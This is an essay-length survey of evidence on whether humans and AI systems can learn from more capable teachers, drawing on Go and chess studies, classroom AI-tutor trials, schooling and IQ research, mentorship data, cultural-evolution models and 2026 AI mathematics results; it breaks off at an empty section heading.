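The quality of professional Go play hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured it over more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. For each move, KataGo, a program much stronger than any human player, chose its own move in the same position and estimated the player's chance of winning after each. The score was 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a move that gave a 49% chance of winning when KataGo's gave 52% scored 97. Average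 scores began to climb after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and players got access to similar programs in 2017.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, looked more closely at the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019. Leela, the first publicly available program to outplay the best professionals, came out in February 2017. Before then, the average move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterwards, this loss was 0.76 points smaller on average, a fall of about 30%. Players also made about a third fewer serious errors, defined as moves that lowered their chance of winning by at least ten points.

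Nobody assigned players at random to train with AI, so something else might have improved their play. The pattern of gains makes this unlikely. Players under 27 improved more than older ones, and players in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was much lower. Players also chose the program's top-ranked move more often than before. A version of Crazy Stone, a Go program far weaker than the professionals, had come out in 2015 without any visible effect on their play.

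A more serious worry is that Choi and colleagues graded the moves with Leela Zero, a program that many of the players had trained with. A player who picked up one of its quirks would get a better grade even if the quirk were worthless. Game results do not have this problem. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older opponents in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% in the next three years. After adjusting for differences such as rank, Choi and colleagues put the rise at 2.4 percentage points. This is small, but it suggests that the better grades reflected better play.

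Even the top tenth of players narrowed their gap to the program by up to 45%, compared with up to 49% for the bottom fifth. Hardly any human could have taught the top tenth this much, because hardly anyone played better than they did.

Still, professionals who could study with AI programs for nearly three years closed, on average, less than a third of the gap with the programs in their opening moves. AlphaGo Zero had needed only three days to surpass every human player. Once engineers had the right method, then, training a program to play better than any human took much less time than bringing humans up to its level. This does not refute the claim that surpassing is harder than lifting, because that claim is about learners of the same kind, and brains are harder to improve than programs. That difference also makes the slow progress of human players a poor guide to how quickly AI systems can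 learn from one another.

### Memorising or understanding

Go programs show which moves are good but not why, so players may simply be copying them. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes professionals who train daily by reproducing the moves KataGo suggests rather than developing their own style.

Choi and colleagues found a pattern that fits copying. Players gained most in the opening, which is the easiest part of a game to memorise. Over the first 30 moves, younger players improved by 0.20 points per move more than older ones. Averaged over the first 180 moves, their advantage was only 0.05 points, which implies about 0.02 points for moves 31 to 180, a tenth of the opening figure. Choi and colleagues offer another explanation. They suggest that players have more to learn in the opening because the number of possible continuations is greatest there.

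Shin and colleagues tested for memorisation in several ways. They set aside the 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice and found that the other 60% had improved similarly. They also looked at positions that nobody could have prepared for. By the 21st move, 99% of games no longer match any sequence in the records, yet moves 21 to 50 improved too. Players' replies to moves that departed from the program's best line also improved.

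New moves improved the most. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each professional game that created a sequence not seen in any earlier game. Before 2016, these moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the difference was only 0.09 points.

These tests show that players do more than replay stored sequences, but players could still have memorised many small patterns, such as how to respond in one corner, and be applying them in games that are new as a whole. Much human expertise consists of such patterns, and a player who can use them in unfamiliar positions has gained a real ability.

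Professionals have also changed the kind of game they play. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, represent each position as a network of stone groups and contested areas. Two of these are strongly linked if an extra stone on the board tends to shift KataGo's forecast for both. From these links they compute a number called *strategic tension*. The higher it is, the more parts of the board one move can affect, and the harder it is for players to settle each part separately. Tension in professional games peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then settled at a higher level than before the peak, close to that of strong programs.

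AI cannot be the whole cause of the rise in tension, which began around 2008, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals. Higher tension also doesn't mean better play. Beginners' games have the highest tension because they fill the board with small unresolved fights. Cerioli and colleagues also found that human players make more errors as fights accumulate in the middle of the game, while programs seem to keep their error rates low. Professionals have apparently become more willing to enter complicated positions, but their skill at handling them has not improved as much.

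### Practice partners and feedback on request

A program can help people without being better than everyone. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied early chess computers, which reached players in Western Europe from 1977 but Soviet players only from 1989. This gap let them separate the computers' effect from other changes in chess. Using data on more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games, they found that access to the computers improved people's play by making up for a shortage of human training partners.

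Choi and colleagues note that the computers of that time were weaker than the best players, and that only people weaker than the machines benefited. Crazy Stone's failure to help Go professionals is consistent with this. People who trained with computers also got no practice in exploiting typically human mistakes, because the machines did not make them.

Anyone can now get feedback from a chess program that is better than the world champion. Lichess, a free chess website, lets players have their finished games analysed by Stockfish, against which Magnus Carlsen at his peak would expect to score about 12 points in 1,000 games. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, followed about 52,000 people through their first 50 games against the site's chess programs. They rated each person's accuracy of play from 0 to 100, and the average was 88.

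Each analysed defeat was associated with a rise of 0.05 points in a player's later accuracy, and each analysed win with a fall of the same size. Players asked for analysis after 21% of their wins but only 11% of their defeats, so they tended to seek feedback where it was least useful. When Riedl and Bogert adjusted for motivation, even the benefit of analysing defeats disappeared. They concluded that motivated players would have improved as much without the feedback.

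This result is less discouraging than it looks, because the average player had only 1.2 games analysed, far less than a professional's daily study. The adjustment is also open to doubt. It relies partly on treating the date each player first used the analysis feature as mostly random, but keen players probably discover it sooner.

The two studies also differ on who gains more. Weaker Go professionals improved slightly more than stronger ones, but on Lichess the stronger players improved more for each game analysed and were more willing to look at their defeats. The results probably differ because professionals of all levels have to work hard at the game, whereas the stronger players on a free website are often also more committed.

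Riedl and Bogert found that people on the site collectively played a narrower range of openings after updates to the analysis feature, while unrelated updates had the opposite effect. Go players, however, left known sequences earlier than before. Both can happen if everyone abandons the old moves for the same new ones. Less variety could matter for later learning because a model trained on many weaker players can surpass them only if their mistakes differ.

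### Is the strongest player the best helper?

AlphaZero taught itself chess, so it may have learned things about the game that no person knows. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach some of these to four grandmasters. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns that corresponded to the plans it chose, and kept only those that another network could learn from examples and that human games did not already contain.

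The grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles that illustrated these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles, by between 6 and 42 percentage points, although they did not learn one of the concepts.

The experiment had only four participants and no comparison group, so we cannot tell how much of their improvement came from learning the concepts and how much from practising that type of puzzle. If the effect is real, though, it is an unusually pure case of a more capable system raising human ability, because the players were already among the best in the world and learned from examples without any explanation in words. Schut and colleagues still had to do much of the teacher's work by finding concepts that were both new and learnable, since AlphaZero has no means of picking out which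 of its brilliant moves would teach a person most.

A program built for weaker partners can help them more than a stronger program does. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) tested this in two team versions of chess. In one, chance decides which of two teammates makes the next move. In the other, one teammate names a type of piece and the other decides where to move it. A standard engine chooses moves as if it will also make the later ones, so it may enter a position where only one difficult move avoids defeat, which its weaker partner then has to find. Engines designed to allow for the partner's weakness were worse at ordinary chess than an engine based on AlphaZero, but they won more as teammates.

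The partners in these experiments were weaker engines, not people, and nobody measured whether they improved, so the results only describe performance with help. They resemble the capacity gap in distillation, where a less accurate teacher sometimes produces a better student. In both cases, adapting to the weaker party is a separate skill that greater strength does not guarantee.

### Students with and without the assistant

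Game records show what happened to people who chose to use AI, so motivation could explain their results. A randomised trial rules this out by assigning AI by chance. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports one with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty mathematics classes at a Turkish high school. In four 90-minute sessions, some pupils practised with a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that would answer any question. Others used a version that drew on material from their teachers and gave hints instead of solutions. The rest had only their usual resources, such as the textbook. All then took an exam without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to pupils who had no AI.

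| Group | Problems solved in practice | Score in the exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted assistant | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

Practice results were a very poor guide to learning. Both tools greatly improved practice scores, but one harmed learning and the other brought no gain. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that pupils used the unrestricted assistant as a "crutch", getting answers without working them out, and then could not solve problems alone.

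The trial does not show that AI cannot teach mathematics. GPT-4 in 2023 often gave wrong answers to these problems, so the unrestricted assistant was hardly a much stronger agent. Only one of the two versions had the teachers' material, so they differed in more than how readily they gave answers. The exams came straight after practice, so they did not measure what pupils remembered months later.

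A university trial had a much better result. In 2025, Gregory Kestin and colleagues reported on 194 Harvard physics students who each took one lesson with an AI tutor and another in a class built around group problem-solving. On tests taken straight after the lessons, the students learned about twice as much with the tutor. *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*, which summarises the trial, adds that students spent less time with the tutor and reported more engagement. The class was a demanding comparison, since students usually learn more from such classes than from lectures. However, the instructors had designed the tutor carefully around two particular lessons, and the result may not hold over a whole course.

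In surgical training, AI tutors have done slightly better than human experts. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* combined four studies with 268 participants who practised simulated operations. Those with AI tutoring scored 0.20 points higher (plausible range 0.01 to 0.39) than those taught by experts, on a scale of technical skill that experts filled in. Confidence in this result is rated low in the review. An AI tutor has to assess a trainee's technique, which is much easier than operating on a patient, so, like a verifier, it can be useful without being able to do the task itself.

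AI can also affect pupils indirectly, through their teachers. FutureEd, an education research organisation, describes a randomised trial in spring 2025 with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of private schools in Turkey. The draft paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, came out in June 2026. Alp Sungu, who worked on this trial and the GPT-4 one, suspects that teachers let AI write homework, notes and lesson plans with very little input, and that the materials were not good enough.

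### Learning at work

Some of the best evidence that people keep what they learn from AI comes from a call centre. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents using it resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and the least skilled gained most. During outages, agents who had worked with the assistant still handled conversations faster than they had before it arrived, which suggests that they had become more capable themselves.

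The assistant had learned from past conversations, including those of the company's best agents. The other agents therefore largely learned the methods of their more skilled colleagues, so the study gives little evidence about learning from superhuman AI. The study was also not randomised, although the assistant's gradual introduction allowed a comparison with agents who did not yet have it.

People can learn less when they use AI for an unfamiliar task. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. On a quiz soon afterwards, those who had an AI assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who did not. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score higher than those who had it write the code. The call-centre agents may have avoided this problem because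 they still had to read each suggestion and decide whether it suited the customer.

### What limits the transfer

Reduced effort is the best-supported explanation because it accounts for results in several settings, including the pupils who did worse after practising with an unrestricted assistant and the programmers who let AI write their code. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of classroom studies, reports that students who depend too much on chatbots form weaker memories of the material, and that skipping the struggle of learning can hold back their reasoning. A working paper from June 2026, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, also points to reduced effort. One of its researchers told FutureEd that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science.

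Lack of effort can limit what people learn from AI tools, but designers can address this. An AI tutor can withhold answers until a pupil has made an attempt, as a good human teacher would. Learners can also choose to attempt problems before seeing the answer. This may be why Go professionals, whose income depends on playing without help, benefited from AI when many pupils did not.

A second obstacle is the lack of usable explanations. An engine can show a player that it rates one move at 54% and another at 51%, but the reason may lie in thousands of continuations that no person could follow. Players have to guess at a principle and test it on other positions. Modern Go programs make this easier by showing several good moves with their winning chances and a likely continuation, whereas chess computers of the 1980s showed only the move they played. The experiment with grandmasters suggests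 that well-chosen examples can partly replace explanations.

Language models can explain themselves in words, but an explanation helps only if it is correct and the learner can follow it. A learner who knows little about a subject will find it hard to notice when an explanation is wrong.

The learner's capacity is harder to change. Cerioli and colleagues suggest that human Go players settle weak groups early because working memory cannot hold many open fights at once. When the researchers limited KataGo to about 100 steps of search per move, a small difference in tension between the program and professionals remained. That is consistent with a memory limit, but the researchers did not test anyone's memory, and players may prefer safer positions. The review of surgical tutoring found that trainees with an AI tutor reported more mental effort unrelated to the skill. Too much feedback can use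 up the attention a trainee needs for learning.

A limit on human memory would restrict how far people's capability can be raised, but it would restrict AI only indirectly. The effect on AI would be greatest where AI systems depend on human judges, though these systems can help judges break large questions into smaller ones.

### Beyond the skill taught

None of these studies shows a gain in general ability, mainly because none was designed to measure one. The Go studies measured skill at Go, the grandmasters' final puzzles came from the concepts they had just studied, and the pupils' exams covered the topics they had practised. A teacher can improve someone's skill in one area without making them better at learning other skills.

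The widest transfer found here is still within the same game. Go players improved in positions they had never seen, and on Lichess the link between analysing defeats and playing better also held in games against people. But the gains in Go were much smaller after the opening, so it would be surprising if they carried over to mathematics or medicine.

A convincing test would randomly assign people to study one subject with or without an AI tutor for a year or more, then measure how fast both groups learned something unrelated without AI. Such a test matters for the successor curve because designing AI systems draws on many abilities, and new designers constantly have to learn things that nobody could have taught them in advance.

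## What people gain from more able people

Nobody has tested whether years of study with an AI tutor would raise people's general ability, but school reforms have come close to testing this for human teachers. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway extended compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* explains that the timing was essentially random, so researchers could compare young men who had grown up under the old rule and the new one. More than 100,000 of them had taken an intelligence test at 19, on entering military service. The researchers estimated that each extra year of school added 3.7 IQ points. (The average IQ is 100, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.)

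### What a year of school adds

More able people tend to stay in education longer, so simply comparing graduates with early leavers would exaggerate the effect of schooling. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 28 studies, covering more than 600,000 people, that dealt with this problem in three ways.

| People compared | IQ points per extra year | Main weakness |
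|---|---|---|
| Adults with more or less education but similar test scores when young | 1.2 | The early tests measured ability imperfectly |
| People schooled before and after a change in the law | 2.1 | The gain applies mainly to pupils who would have left early |
| Children born just before or after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 | Nobody followed the children into adulthood |

The lowest figure may still be too high. If two teenagers get the same score on an imperfect test and only one goes on to university, that one was probably already a little more able. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, a later reanalysis, found a smaller benefit from higher education after correcting for this. The highest figure, from children aged about ten, depends partly on what the tests covered. The children gained 6.2 points a year on tests of school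 subjects and 3.8 on other tests.

The changes in the law give the best estimate of a lasting gain, because the benefit showed no sign of declining with age, even in people tested at around 70. A gain of 2.1 points would move an average person to about the 55th percentile. If the gains kept adding up, that person would need 17 extra years of school to reach the top 1%. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study of whether the gains add up, and thought the benefit might well level off. Teachers can therefore make pupils more able, contrary to what one argument against the proportionality thesis supposes, but the gains are far too small to bring an average pupil to Turing's level.

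### Gains that fade

Programmes for very young children have a poorer record. In 2015, the psychologist John Protzko combined 39 randomised trials of attempts to raise children's intelligence, with 7,584 participants. UC Santa Barbara's *The Fadeout Effect* describes this as the first quantitative analysis of how such gains fade across nearly every known method. The children's scores rose, but their advantage disappeared after the programmes ended because they lost the IQ points they had gained, not because the other children caught up. Since IQ compares children with others of the same age, they had not necessarily forgotten anything, but they had stopped learning fast enough to stay ahead.

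In Medical Xpress' *Beneficial effects of interventions to raise intelligence in young children fade* (2015), Protzko cautioned that nobody had followed adolescents or adults for long enough to know whether their gains fade too. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest that the gains from extra schooling may last longer because schooling leads to more demanding work, which keeps people's abilities in use.

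Another possible explanation for fading is that the programmes taught children how to do the tests without making them more intelligent. Protzko checked this in a trial of 985 children that ran from birth to age three. He separated out *g*, the general ability that psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Neuroscience News' *Environmental Intervention Can Temporarily Raise General Intelligence* reports that the programme raised *g* itself at age three, but that no effect remained at five or eight.

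We don't know whether ordinary schooling raises general ability. Most of the studies in Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's meta-analysis looked at scores on particular tests and did not estimate *g*. Pupils did gain on tests of reasoning and memory as well as knowledge, which hints at a broad effect. But *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* points out that school could produce this pattern either by exercising memory and reasoning enough to strengthen them, or by teaching strategies and test-taking skills that are useful on many tests. A pupil who has learned to rule out the wrong answers first will do better on nearly any multiple-choice test, but will not be any better at designing a machine.

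### Abler teachers

If ability helps a person to teach, pupils should learn more from more able teachers. *The Value of Smarter Teachers* (Hanushek, Piopiunik and Wiederhold, 2019) compared teachers' test results with their pupils' in 31 countries. Pupils did better where teachers scored higher, but this alone is weak evidence that the teachers' ability was the cause, since a country with good schools will have both able teachers and able pupils.

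Hanushek and colleagues therefore also compared subjects within each country. If a country's teachers are stronger in mathematics than in reading, and its pupils are too, the teachers' skill is a more likely cause than national wealth or a culture that values education, which should help pupils in both subjects. The comparison supported the link between teachers' skills and pupils' results. A national enthusiasm for mathematics could still explain why both teachers and pupils are good at it, because today's teachers were once pupils in the same schools. But their other checks also suggested that the teachers' skill was the cause.

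This differs from the capacity gap in distillation, where a better teacher sometimes produces a worse student. One reason may be that schoolteachers are far ahead of their pupils in knowledge but not in ability, and once took the same lessons.

### Learners who cannot follow

Attempts to teach language to apes involved a much wider gap in ability. In the 1970s, the psychologist Herbert Terrace and his colleagues taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned about 125 signs in under four years, but his combinations of signs usually stayed short, and the few long ones mostly repeated the same requests. After studying video recordings, Terrace concluded that Nim was largely imitating what his teachers had just signed.

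A bonobo named Kanzi did better. As an infant he learned the meanings of keyboard symbols while researchers were trying to teach them to his adoptive mother. Later he correctly carried out about 70% of several hundred spoken English requests, slightly more than a two-year-old girl did on the same test. Kanzi never went far beyond this level, whereas an ordinary child soon does.

The teaching may have mattered. Kanzi learned by living among people who used the symbols, while Nim had formal lessons from dozens of teachers, most of whom were not fluent in sign language. The two apes also belonged to different species. But the people who spoke English to Kanzi were fluent, and more eloquent speakers would hardly have helped him. At least in his case, the limit was probably the ape's brain. Teachers' failure to overcome a limit in the learner is no evidence about what they could build from other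 materials.

### Scientists and their mentors

Human learners sometimes surpass their teachers, or no field would advance. Science is a good place to study how, because records of who supervised whom go back decades. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) followed 37,157 scientists who published between 1960 and 2017. Students whose supervisors later won a prize were 5.2 times as likely to win one as other students.

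Students of good mentors may do well partly because good mentors attract good students. Ma and colleagues tried to account for this by matching each future prizewinner with supervisors who had nearly the same record until the year of the prize, including citations, number of students and university rank. They counted only those students of the prizewinners who graduated before the prize, and so could not have chosen their supervisor because of it. After further adjustments, these students were 2.1 times as likely to win a prize as the matched supervisors' students and 1.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. The paper's abstract gives a two- to fourfold increase, which is higher than these adjusted figures.

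The two groups of students seem to have been similar at the start. They found first jobs at universities of similar rank, and for about ten years the prizewinners' students had the weaker records, with 28 citations a year compared with 37. But a student who knows a field well may recognise a brilliant supervisor whose publication record looks ordinary. A mentor who has won a prize can also recommend former students for prizes. The adjusted figures probably include both effects and so overstate what the students learned.

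The most successful students tended to work on different topics from their mentors and to write few papers with them. Writing every paper with a mentor, rather than none, was associated with about 4.5 times lower odds of winning a prize. This may be because the most able students leave their mentors sooner. Still, if mentors passed on only their knowledge of a topic, the students who kept to that topic should have benefited most.

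Students can also combine what they learn from several people. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) studied more than 95,000 scientists and measured success by how many doctoral students each later supervised. Having several supervisors helped. Scientists whose supervisors came from different specialities were more likely to supervise many students, but also more likely to supervise none.

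These findings don't show that having a mentor makes much difference to most people. *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence* cites a combined analysis of 166 studies that found a correlation of 0.19 between having a mentor and academic success, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation in academic success. Ma and colleagues also compared students with one another, not with their mentors, so we can't tell from their figures how often students surpass their mentors.

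### How a tradition can improve when most learners fall short

Skills can improve from one generation to the next even if learners rarely surpass their teachers. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains why in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), using a model in which N people all try to copy the most skilled person, for example the best maker of fishing nets. Copying is imperfect, and most learners end up worse than their teacher.

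Let h be the teacher's skill. A learner's most likely result is h − a, so a measures how much copying usually loses. The results vary by an amount b, because people make different mistakes and some of the mistakes turn out to be improvements. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve in which a few learners do much better than the rest. The chance that a learner's skill ends up no higher than x is

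exp(−e^(−(x − h + a)/b)).

The chance that all N learners end up no higher than x is this expression raised to the power N. That gives the same formula with a replaced by a − b ln N, so the best of many learners does as well as a single learner who loses much less in copying. The mean of a Gumbel distribution is 0.577b above its most likely value. On average, then, the best learner differs from the teacher by

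−a + b(0.577 + ln N).

The next generation copies that learner, so the average skill of the whole group changes by the same amount each generation.

Suppose that a = 5 and b = 1. Each learner then has a 0.67% chance of beating the teacher.

| Learners | Chance that at least one beats the teacher | Average change in skill per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | −2.1 |
| 50 | 29% | −0.5 |
| 100 | 49% | +0.2 |
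| 1,000 | 99.9% | +2.5 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | +4.8 |

The change becomes positive once there are more than about 83 learners. A piano teacher might therefore teach for a lifetime without training a pianist better than themselves, while piano playing as a whole keeps improving, because with enough teachers and pupils somebody surpasses the best pianist.

With 1,000 learners, the successor curve for the whole group is f(c) = c + 2.5, which has no ceiling. But advanced skills are usually harder to copy, which can create a ceiling. Suppose a starts at 5 and rises by 1 for every 10 points of skill. A group of 1,000 then stops improving at about 25 points, and a group of 10,000 at about 48. The ceiling depends on how many learners there are and how hard the skill is to copy, and it could be far above the first teacher's level.

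### Tasmania and the critics

Henrich developed the model to explain why people in Tasmania had such simple tools when Europeans arrived. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia 10,000 to 12,000 years ago. The Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, compared with hundreds on the mainland, and had stopped making bone tools about 3,500 years ago. Henrich estimated that they had about 800 people learning a given skill. With b = 1, that is more than enough for a simple skill (a = 5) to improve, but a complicated one (a = 9) needs about 4,550 learners and could disappear without them.

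In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues rejected both the history and the model. The Tasmanians gave up making bone points, which took little more than breaking a bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone, but they still wove baskets and built seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues also found that six of eight suitable studies showed no link between a society's size and the complexity of its culture. In their simulations, the advantage of a large group disappeared if learners copied only their parents or whatever most people did.

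In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied that the model never required everyone to copy the best person. If learners do so only a share p of the time and otherwise copy their parents, the change in skill is multiplied by p, but the number of learners needed stays the same. They cited evidence that people in small societies learn first from their parents and later from anyone who is clearly better. They also objected that several of the six negative studies used much the same data, and that a census does not measure how many people learn from one another.

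The assumed distribution matters too, because progress in the model depends on rare, very good results. If the results followed an ordinary bell curve with the same average and spread, the group would need about 2,000 learners instead of 83. Henrich and colleagues answer this point by citing Bell (2015), *Linking Observed Learning Patterns to the Evolution of Cultural Complexity*, a study of women in Tonga who were learning a new weaving technique. The women's results fitted the Gumbel distribution.

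Experiments on group size have given conflicting results. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes one in which 366 male students, in groups of 2 to 16, drew arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game. The researchers reported that larger groups did better, but Andersson and Read reanalysed the same data in *Group size and cultural complexity* (2014) and found that larger groups did worse. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Fay, De Kleine and colleagues had people build paper planes, and the smaller groups improved most.

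One likely reason for the disagreement is that a large group helps only if its members can find the best example to copy. *A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change* suggests that more learners speed up progress when everyone can see who performs best, but that a very large number of similar options may overwhelm them. Learners don't have to understand why the best example works. In some experiments covered by *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, skills improved simply because people copied whatever had succeeded.

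The archaeological case is therefore weak, and the threshold of 83 is only an illustration. But the criticism doesn't affect the mathematical point that a group can repeatedly surpass its best member even if nearly every learner falls short, as long as the learners vary enough and later ones can tell whom to copy.

### From people to programs

AI developers can use the same combination of many learners, varied attempts and selection of the best. They already do so when they train many versions of a model and keep the one that scores highest.

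Unlike Henrich's net-makers, they can also copy a program exactly. If none of a round's ten new versions beats the old one, they can keep the old one and try again. In the example with a = 5 and b = 1, ten human learners per generation would gradually lose the skill. A program that makes ten attempts per round and keeps its best version would improve about once in 15 rounds, and the failed rounds would use only time and computing power. There is no minimum number of learners, although progress may be very slow.

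Variety is harder to get, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and a thousand learners that did so would be worth little more than one. Selection can also be harder for AI designers than for net-makers, because anyone can see which net catches the most fish, but finding out which model is best at designing AI systems takes much longer.

The limits on human learners apply least to AI, because brains cannot be enlarged or copied. Every child has to start from the beginning, and a generation takes decades. Engineers can start the next system from a copy of the best existing one, or build a larger network when the old one can learn no more. Small IQ gains from schooling and the failure to teach apes fluent language are therefore poor evidence for a ceiling on AI.

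## AI above human level and AI used to build AI

Mathematics is a good test of whether AI has stalled near human level, because experts have worked on its famous problems for generations and a computer can check a finished proof. Over five days in November 2026, AI systems helped settle three questions that had been open for decades or longer.

### Proofs that experts had not found

The oldest was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. Mathematicians have a good estimate of how many prime numbers lie below any given number, and the hypothesis puts a tight limit on the error in that estimate. It is usually stated as a claim about where the zeta function equals zero. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis in August 2026, but it increased the share of zeros that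 mathematicians can show to lie where the hypothesis places them.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the whole hypothesis. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. It is 17 million lines long, which is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). A group of independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it and reported the next day that every step was valid. An earlier success came in September, when OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for flowing fluids.

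Alpöge did part of the thinking. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But nobody has yet produced a version that a person could follow. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge's own attempt ran to more than 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Proof checkers could still confirm that the proof was correct, so the people involved did not have to recognise a good answer themselves.

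The second result, VP ≠ VNP, concerns two similar quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, the two formulas still differ only in their signs. Each has more than two quintillion terms for a 20 × 20 matrix. The determinant has a shortcut that takes a few thousand multiplications for a matrix that size, and since the late 1970s mathematicians had suspected that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that the mathematicians were right, showing that the number of additions and multiplications the permanent needs grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson covers the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Lance Fortnow, who studies such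 questions, called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

The third result is about how many steps it takes to multiply two n × n matrices. The method taught in school takes about n³. Decades of work had reduced this to about n^2.37, and many researchers expected the exponent to eventually reach 2. In October, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that takes about n^2.25 steps, and on 24 November it released a proof that no method can do better. Andreas Maier describes both in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the new method takes about a third as many steps as the n^2.37 method.

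This last case is the hardest to reconcile with the view that AI can only catch up with people. In the AlphaEvolve experiments, a hint that a better answer existed was a large advantage, and most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis. For matrix multiplication, however, the prevailing expectation was wrong, so a model that relied on the consensus in its training data would have been misled. The proof also sets a real ceiling, since no exponent below 9/4 is possible, but this ceiling comes from the problem and not from the ability of whoever works on it.

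Someone who believes in a ceiling near human level could object that proving theorems, like playing chess, is different from designing AI systems. This objection is weaker for Claude than for AlphaZero, because Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes code and helps run experiments at the company that trains it. Still, mathematical results can be checked more reliably than much of the work of designing AI.

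### Tests with and without a clear answer

Exam-style tests give the same impression as the proofs. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version in September 2026 and solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish between strong models.

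A saturated test can look like a ceiling on capability. Scores on FrontierMath will level off from now on even if the models keep improving, because no score can exceed 100%. People write most tests and usually set problems that people can solve, so a graph of test scores will often flatten near the level of human experts.

Results are much lower on ordinary paid work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly every problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier, but it fell short of the professional on almost four out of five freelance jobs.

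If a judge always preferred one of two results, two equally good designers would each win half the time. A model equal to professionals could therefore score about 50% rather than 100%, or somewhat more if the judge often declared a tie. At 41.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 is probably still below professional level, but by less than the figure first suggests.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between what AI achieves on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The contrast between the two tests and the earlier account of verifiers both fit that description. But the score on freelance work rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, so progress there has not stalled. Any ceiling near human level in open-ended work would not be visible yet, because the systems are only now approaching that level.

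### An outside look at Anthropic

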